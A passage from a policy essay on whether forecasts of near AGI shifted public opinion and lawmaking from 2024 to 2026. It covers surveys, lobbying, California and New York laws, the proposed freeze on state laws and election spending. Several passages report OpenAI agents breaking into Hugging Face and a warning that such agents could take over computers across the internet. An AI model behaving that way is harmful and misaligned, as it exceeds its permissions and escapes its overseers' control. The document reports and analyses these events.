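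Participants may also not have believed the early date. Menon and Zhang suggested that 2060 might have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. In early 2024, someone who had seen ChatGPT invent facts could reasonably doubt that AI would replace nurses within two years. Or participants may already have expected powerful AI very soon and so learned nothing new from the 2026 text. Menon and Zhang didn't test how credible people found the forecasts, so their results don't show whether participants disbelieved the early date or already expected it.

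Even people who believe a forecast and worry about it may not want the government to respond. They may distrust officials, or prefer to prepare on their own by saving money or learning another trade. Menon and Zhang cite other research in which making a risk feel closer didn't necessarily increase support for policies to reduce it.

### How far the result applies to AGI warnings

The experiment was about jobs, and the policies were mostly ways to help workers. Limits on automation came closest to AI regulation. The texts didn't warn of a catastrophe, and a person who sees no need for a basic income might still want inspectors to test a system that could escape human control.

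Participants also read one short text only once, whereas advocates repeat their message for months, and people may hear it from friends or politicians they trust. The survey took place before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking ability. A forecast that AI will replace software engineers within two years would probably seem more believable now, though it might also be less surprising.

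Hearing that AGI is near could raise support for regulation among some people and lower it among others. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about how automation was likely to affect jobs. The information reduced their worries, but it changed their policy demands in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. If a near date for AGI raised support for regulation by ten points among the half of the public who believed it, and lowered support by ten points among the half who thought it was hype, the average wouldn't change.

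Survey experiments also can't show whether an announcement gets attention, because every participant has to read the text. Outside a survey, an announcement might prompt a few thousand people to write to their legislators without changing average opinion. In an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring political action by recording whether participants signed online petitions. They found that people knew little about AI but were pessimistic about its effect on jobs, and that many already wanted the government to intervene.

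### Other messages about AI and automation

Menon and Zhang's result resembles Zhang's earlier findings. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three experiments in which Zhang found that making people more aware of workplace automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. It also didn't reduce their opposition to globalisation, which might have fallen if they had started blaming machines instead of foreign competition.

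Information about people's own occupations had a clearer effect. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. This changed how much tax and government support the workers wanted. Before hearing this, workers in food preparation or transport put their own chance of losing their job to automation at nearly one half on average, compared with less than a quarter for those in education.

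Voters may therefore respond more to a personal risk than to a predicted date. But the two experiments also had different participants and asked about different policies, so personal relevance may not explain the different results. A direct test would give some people a date, some a personal risk and some both.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to the public about AI's most severe risks won't build the movement needed to demand action. Its examples of films that drew public attention to an issue include *Blackfish*, about captive killer whales, and *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war. The second example complicates the argument, because nuclear war is as catastrophic as most AI scenarios and the film made it concrete by showing what it would do to ordinary people in Kansas. Advocates may be able to make an AI catastrophe concrete in the same way, and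 Lifland wrote a detailed story partly for that reason.

### Experts who read Aschenbrenner

Experts might respond more than the public to a careful argument that AGI is near. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after a short reading. Field assigned each person one of four texts at random:

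- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about alignment
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mainly about other technologies
- part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, with its vivid account of the near future
- a *Wired* article on preventing misuse of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction and served as the control

Readers became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risk, but the change was too small to rule out chance. They responded similarly to Aschenbrenner's near-term story and the *Wired* article. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

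Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have detected only large differences between the texts' effects. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Field measured opinions only once after the reading, so the survey can't show whether anyone changed their mind after more thought.

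Some written comments show how an argument that gives a date for AGI can fail to persuade experts. One reader complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, and another compared the argument to older predictions based on the number of transistors on a chip. Both attacked the forecasting method instead of discussing whether AGI would be dangerous, much as Holly Elmore had warned audiences would. Field published only selected comments, so they don't show how common this reaction was.

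Before the reading, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about. Experts who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less concerned, and Field took this as a sign that unfamiliarity may cause some of the scepticism. But the concern could come first, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks. The sample also included safety researchers, who already know the vocabulary of AI safety.

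### How soon the public already expected AGI

Many Americans already expected AGI soon before the 2024 experiment. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a median forecast of two years until AGI in the 2023 AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), run by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports similar expectations among 2,000 American adults surveyed in autumn 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Swedes gave very different answers in a survey of 1,026 people, described in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025).

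| Survey | What the question described | What people expected |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, United States, 2023 | AI with "general intelligence" | Median of two years |
| AIMS, United States, 2023 | Human-level AI | Median of five years |
| Future of Life Institute, United States, 2025 | Expert-level AI | 49% said within two years |
| Future of Life Institute, United States, 2025 | Superhuman AI | 49% said within five years |
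| Swedish survey | Computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28% thought it would happen, mostly after more than 20 years |

Part of the gap between the two countries probably comes from differences in the questions. The Swedish survey first asked whether AI would ever do every type of job, including physical work, and most people said no. The American median of two years was for "general intelligence", a phrase that some people may have applied to a good chatbot. According to *Public opinion on AI safety*, 10% of participants in the AIMS survey thought ChatGPT was already sentient. The median for human-level AI was also three years later than for general intelligence. So the answers don't show that half of Americans expected AI to be able to do any expert's job by 2025.

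Still, a forecast of AGI in 2026 can't have surprised many participants in Menon and Zhang's experiment, and support for regulation had limited room to grow. In the AIMS survey, 63% already favoured a ban on AI smarter than humans, and in the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development. If a near date had persuaded one in ten of the other 27%, support would have risen by less than three points, too little for an experiment of that size to detect reliably.

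Short timelines and strong support for regulation may occur together without one causing the other. Distrust could explain much of the support, since only 23% of American adults in the AIMS survey trusted AI companies to put safety before profits. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used the same survey to study how trust and perceived risk relate to support for AI rules. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* (Vesely and Kim, 2024) found that people's views on strict oversight in Germany and Spain were associated with their age, their attitudes to risk and whether they expected AI to displace jobs. These studies compare people who already hold different views, so they can't show what would happen if an announcement changed someone's expectations.

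### *AI 2027* and the attention that didn't come

Support for a policy matters less politically if few voters care much about it. One measure of this is a regular poll that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In the *AI 2027* scenario, 20% of Americans name AI by October 2027, after a leak reveals how dangerous the leading company's model is.

Real attention has grown much more slowly. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecaster expected at the start of 2025 that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology by the end of the year. The result was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% in 2024. A few forecasters had predicted more than 5%, some because they expected job losses and safety worries to cause a surge of concern. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded this as *AI 2027*'s biggest error. They thought AI had become much more prominent over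 the previous year, although the poll didn't show it, and wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure.

The objection to this measure is convenient, since it came after the measure had gone against a forecast, but it has merit. A person can become much more worried about AI and still name inflation as the most important problem. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. The poll is therefore a poor measure of how many people worry about AI, but a reasonable one of how many put it first, which matters to politicians deciding what to campaign on.

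Forecasters still expect a large increase. On the Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, the estimate for January 2028 was 11.7%, about 19 times the 2025 result. People who spend their time forecasting AI may again be overestimating how much everyone else thinks about it.

### What made people worried by late 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans said they were concerned about AI, even if few ranked it first. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought development was too fast and 8% too slow. A September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.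 A YouGov poll in March 2025 had found 37% concerned that AI could end the human race. The questions were different, so fear of extinction may not have doubled in 18 months.

In Gallup polls that asked a comparable question, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Shorter timelines don't explain this increase well, because in 2023 many Americans already expected AGI within about two years, and in 2025 about half expected expert-level AI within two years. If people expected AGI about equally soon throughout, something else must have made them more negative. This comparison of timelines is rough, because the surveys used different terms and people may have taken the same forecast more seriously in 2025 than in 2023.

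A prediction with a deadline can get wide agreement if it is about something people can already see happening. *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) reported in May 2026 that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. But the respondents may have reached that view from news about hiring or their own job searches, without having heard of Amodei.

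*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Using AI doesn't seem to be the main reason for the increase. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers on average saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work. Familiarity doesn't seem to reassure people either. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans' views of AI science didn't improve between 2024 and 2025, although more of them had started using AI.

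Events may explain more of the concern about human survival than the announcements do. The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls came after the alarm over Mythos in April and the news in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Those incidents gave people examples of AI that was hard to control, which a predicted date for AGI can't do. But during those months company heads were also announcing that AGI was near, so the timing of the polls doesn't show how much the incidents and the announcements each contributed.

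An experiment could separate them by having some people read about the Hugging Face break-in, some read a forecast of AGI by 2028, and some read both, and then asking everyone whether the government should test new models before release. If people who read both gave the same answers as people who read only about the break-in, advocates of testing could leave out the date and avoid the risk of being wrong about it.

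## How short timelines are used in lobbying and lawmaking

Lobbyists need to convince only a governor or a few dozen legislators that AGI is near, not the whole public. They have used short timelines to argue both for and against regulation, and some companies have done both. Supporters of regulation argue that AI is improving too fast to wait for proof of harm. Opponents argue that slowing down could let a rival build a decisive technology first.

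### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue developers over a catastrophe.

The bill's supporters suggested that dangerous AI was close, though the bill itself gave no date. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, writing that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as helping people make biological weapons.

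Many opponents didn't think AGI was near. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk. Several California Democrats in Congress complained that it dealt with hypothetical dangers and neglected existing ones such as discrimination. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state.

The state senate approved the final version by 30 votes to 9, but Newsom vetoed it. He accepted the argument from urgency, agreeing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones used in sensitive settings could be just as dangerous.

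### Anthropic's forecast for the White House

In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the White House, which had asked for advice on a national AI plan, that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone for days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment and robots. This is close to most definitions of AGI. Anthropic also stated without qualification that the technology would be built under the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

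The company used this forecast to support requests that would push AI development in different directions.

| What Anthropic asked for | Why a near date makes it urgent | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Government teams to test models for biological and hacking risks | Agencies need time to hire experts and design tests | Could later delay dangerous models |
| Tighter limits on chips for China | Chips sold now could train a rival's powerful AI | Slows a rival |
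| 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Training one leading model would take about five | Speeds up American AI |
| AI tools throughout the federal government | Agencies should benefit early | Brings AI companies more customers |

Anthropic was cautious about binding rules. It thought the government should require developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks, but that officials first needed a way to gather that evidence. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* found nothing particularly stringent in the safety requests.

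The forecast also became firmer as Anthropic repeated it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an October 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The submission also said "could", but Anthropic's website summarised it as "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and Transformer quoted that version. Anthropic had turned an early possibility into the expected date, a mistake similar to the one newspapers later made with *AI 2027*.

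When the administration published its plan in July 2025, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. It praised faster permits for data centres and power, federal use of AI and support for safety testing, but still wanted stricter export controls and a transparency standard. That same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China, a chip Anthropic had specifically asked it to control. The White House had wanted more data centres and power anyway, so its agreement with Anthropic on those points doesn't show that the forecast persuaded anyone.

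Amodei kept using short timelines to argue for chip controls. In January 2026, he wrote that China was several years behind in making advanced chips and that the "critical period" for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

OpenAI drew a different conclusion in its own March 2025 submission. It wanted people to be free to benefit from AGI, protected from both autocratic governments and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". It asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for companies working voluntarily with the federal government.

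### The proposed ten-year freeze on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back in their race with China.

Amodei objected to the freeze in the *New York Times*, arguing that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he warned that the freeze was too long given the pace of technical progress and could leave nobody overseeing AI. He asked for a national transparency standard instead.

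This argument is stronger than most arguments from timelines because it doesn't depend on a short timeline. Eli Lifland's median forecast that summer was that AGI would arrive in 2033, when the freeze would still have been in force. Even someone with a median of 2040 might see a substantial chance of AGI before the states got their powers back.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze. The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the freeze's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed. The compromise failed when Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support, saying that states needed to be able to protect their citizens until Congress passed laws on children's safety and privacy online. Many governors and state attorneys general objected to losing their powers, and neither their objection nor Blackburn's depended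 on AGI being near.

### The state laws that passed

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which has similar requirements, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

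The change in the bill explains Newsom's move from veto to signature much better than shorter timelines do. Publishing a safety plan costs a company far less than an audit or a lawsuit, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their forecasts later by the summer of 2025.

After the veto, Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice. They wrote that they didn't know whether those who feared the most extreme risks were right, but that the consequences of inaction would be extremely severe if they were. This argument from probability gave Newsom a reason to act without accepting anyone's predicted date for AGI.

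Anthropic supported both laws, and a similar one in Illinois in early 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that the company had favoured transparency because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules written too early could have imposed pointless work and missed the worst risks. Expecting AGI soon makes a law more urgent but doesn't help legislators decide what to put in it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, points out that governments still disagree about key definitions and whom the rules should cover.

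### From building faster to slowing down

Amodei wrote in the same essay that if AI kept improving at the established rate for "only a year or two longer", powerful AI would probably follow. He now wanted the government to regulate the most advanced models like aircraft. Outside experts would test them for four dangers (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three), and the government could block any model that posed unacceptable risks.

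Six weeks later, AI company employees went further in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. They weren't asking it to slow AI down yet. OpenAI endorsed the statement, saying it believed the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

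The statement came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its own training because of the break-in, and that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

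In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

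He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared using them for this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By this argument, extra time is most useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous. But a government that waits until then may have no way to make companies slow down. Writing about the July statement, Mowshowitz argued that companies and governments would be unable to coordinate unless they had prepared in advance.

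In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers backed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. A letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website that month asked the companies to agree on a pace immediately and let third parties verify it. Its writers appealed to companies rather than legislators because they thought AI was likely to advance too quickly to rely on laws, though they didn't see such an agreement as a substitute for legislation.

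### Anthropic's bill and its November plan

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Anthropic bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

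The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Amodei had asked for a power to block models that posed unacceptable risks, which need not be imminent. To judge imminence, a court would want evidence of when the harm might happen, which forecasters disagree about. If officials thought a model had a 10% chance of causing a disaster over the next three years, they might call that risk unacceptable but would struggle to prove that it was imminent.

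Amodei published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. Its five parts were risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. He still opposed a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The plan therefore argues both that AI is advancing too fast to leave unregulated and that a rival is too close for companies to stop.

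Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo the same day proposing shared limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence and a requirement that companies prove their safeguards before each further step. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November plan had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

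### What the election money bought

The two sides also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife also made large donations. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the group's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them.

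The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to its associated non-profit, Public First Action, on condition that the money didn't go to elections.

Brockman's position shows that a person's timeline is a poor guide to the policies they support. In September 2026 he said of AGI, "I do think we're there", while helping to fund the network that opposed state regulation. In November he co-wrote the memo asking for limits on superintelligence. He may want one national rule instead of fifty state ones. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, an argument that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

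The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge's analysis of election filings gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

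Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest expenditure in a close race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The networks and their affiliates spent $79 million on 68 seats over the cycle. Most of the Republicans that either side backed in the closest races lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

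These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AGI timelines. The losing candidate in South Carolina was nicknamed "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But the companies' own predictions may have added to the hostility. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked AI systems that, by the industry's own account, would automate jobs "and maybe kill us all". Officials were tired of the predictions too. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI leaders as a political liability.

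### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but that these would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

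If complying with a law cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue on it, based on annualised revenue of about $65 billion in September 2026, while a startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. This difference is a serious objection to any law that covers both, but legislators can exempt the startup. Amodei's June proposal applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and most of SB 53's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Exemptions also have a drawback, since safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

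Critics on the left shared Sacks's suspicion but not his opposition to regulation. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an interest in how any slowdown worked, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Noah (2026) also wanted regulation, but he argued in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't be left to design it.

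Defenders of the companies reply that businesses rarely ask for limits on themselves, and that doing so goes against their short-term interest. The speed limit is the best example. If a company builds a new model every six months and must wait 90 days before using it in research, it can use its newest model there only half the time. That would hurt the leading company most, because its newest model is the most useful.

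Anthropic has also accepted some delays without a law requiring them. Parekh (2026), a technology writer, reported that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a waiting period of its own. The waiting period was only 14 days, which would take up 8% of the same six-month schedule. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen below their original sale price a week earlier, but investors evidently didn't expect the plan to harm the company much.

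A company can sincerely want a rule that also benefits it. A developer caught in a prisoner's dilemma could ask, out of fear, self-interest or both, for a law that binds its rivals. Legislators can judge each clause without knowing which motive is stronger, by asking whether it would reduce the danger and whether it would harm firms that pose little risk.

### Using missed dates against regulation

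Opponents of regulation can cite a failed or revised forecast as evidence that the danger was never real. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said the prediction had been that one company's AI would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent, whereas the leading models were performing at similar levels. Sriram Krishnan argued along the same lines when he said that events had all but disproved imminent AGI.

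Sacks was right that the leading companies were closer together than *AI 2027* had predicted. But the scenario placed rapid self-improvement in 2027, so that prediction was not yet due when he called the forecast a failure. By November 2026 AI was speeding up its own development, and Sacks's objections to Amodei's plan were about costs for small developers. Calling a forecast a failure before its date can therefore damage the critic's credibility too.

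Anthropic's opponents can cite the company's own dates against it. In October 2024 it urged governments to act within eighteen months because the chance to prevent harm was "closing fast". That period ended in April 2026 without a federal law or a catastrophe, though Anthropic announced Mythos that month. The company's forecast for powerful AI has also moved later. In March 2025 it named late 2026 or 2027, while Amodei's "year or two longer" in June 2026 implies mid-2027 to mid-2028. The change is small, and AI has since solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but an official who remembers only "we expect" and "late 2026" could reasonably ask where the promised systems are.

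Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet will be harder to judge, because he said only that such an attack could become possible between March and September 2027. If none happens, he can say that the precautions worked or that nobody tried it.

### Does AGI distract lawmakers from present harms?

The AI Now Institute argues that claims about AGI give governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. If AGI will soon solve every problem, other policies can seem pointless. As an example, the institute cites Eric Schmidt, who argued that people were not organised to solve climate change and that AGI offered a better chance. His argument made the climate harm from data centres seem acceptable. The institute also argues that warnings of extinction have reduced the policy debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

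California's record in 2024 doesn't fit this criticism well. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophe, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, including measures on existing harms such as deepfakes and unlabelled AI-generated content. McGuire reports in *The Coming AI Backlash* that state legislators across the country introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on subjects ranging from disclosure to data centres.

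The criticism applies better to the proposed federal freeze. Supporters of the freeze used the race with China to justify blocking many state laws at once, including laws against discrimination and deepfakes. If it had passed, people would have had less protection from existing systems because of an argument about future AI. However, those who warned of near AGI were not the ones asking for the freeze, and Amodei used his short timeline to argue against it.

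In one online discussion, a critic of AGI hype accepted that AGI might be near but thought officials should review research from across the field rather than rely on the companies' word for it. The critic also thought officials should divide their effort between near and distant risks. Another participant suggested that critics test their proposals by asking whether those would still make sense if AGI were imminent. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection would pass that test, since they are useful whether AGI is two years away or thirty.

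### Did timelines change any votes?

In the clearest account of a legislator changing position in 2026, the legislator was responding to an existing model, as the White House was. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and together they produced the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos and its hacking ability had motivated her.

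Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it had been hard to convince most policymakers while AI looked like an ordinary technology, even though the trend seemed clear to people in the industry. Anthropic had been giving officials a forecast date since at least March 2025, but Amodei credited Mythos, not the forecast, with making the risks undeniable.

Forecasts probably had more influence on which bills were proposed. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a group founded out of concern about catastrophic AI, co-sponsored SB 1047, which led to SB 53. Anthropic wrote a federal bill and gave millions to Public First Action because it expected powerful AI soon. People who thought AGI was fifty years away would have had little reason to do this work in 2024.

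McGuire's case for acting early also depends on a forecast. He calculates that if AI's capabilities keep doubling every four months, the best models at the time of the 2028 presidential election will be 250 times as capable as when he wrote (eight doublings in 32 months). The meaning of "250 times as capable" is unclear, since a model that can finish tasks 250 times as long is not 250 times as good at everything, but his argument requires only that AI change rapidly. He thinks that if Congress waits for a crisis, it will write a hasty law that protects people badly and also harms American companies.

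Uncertainty about the future changed one legislator's position in 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, voted for the budget bill without knowing that it contained the freeze on state AI laws. When she found out, she said she would have voted against it because "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" over ten years. The House had passed the bill 215 to 214. If someone had made that argument to her two weeks earlier, the bill would have failed unless its leaders had removed the freeze or found another vote.
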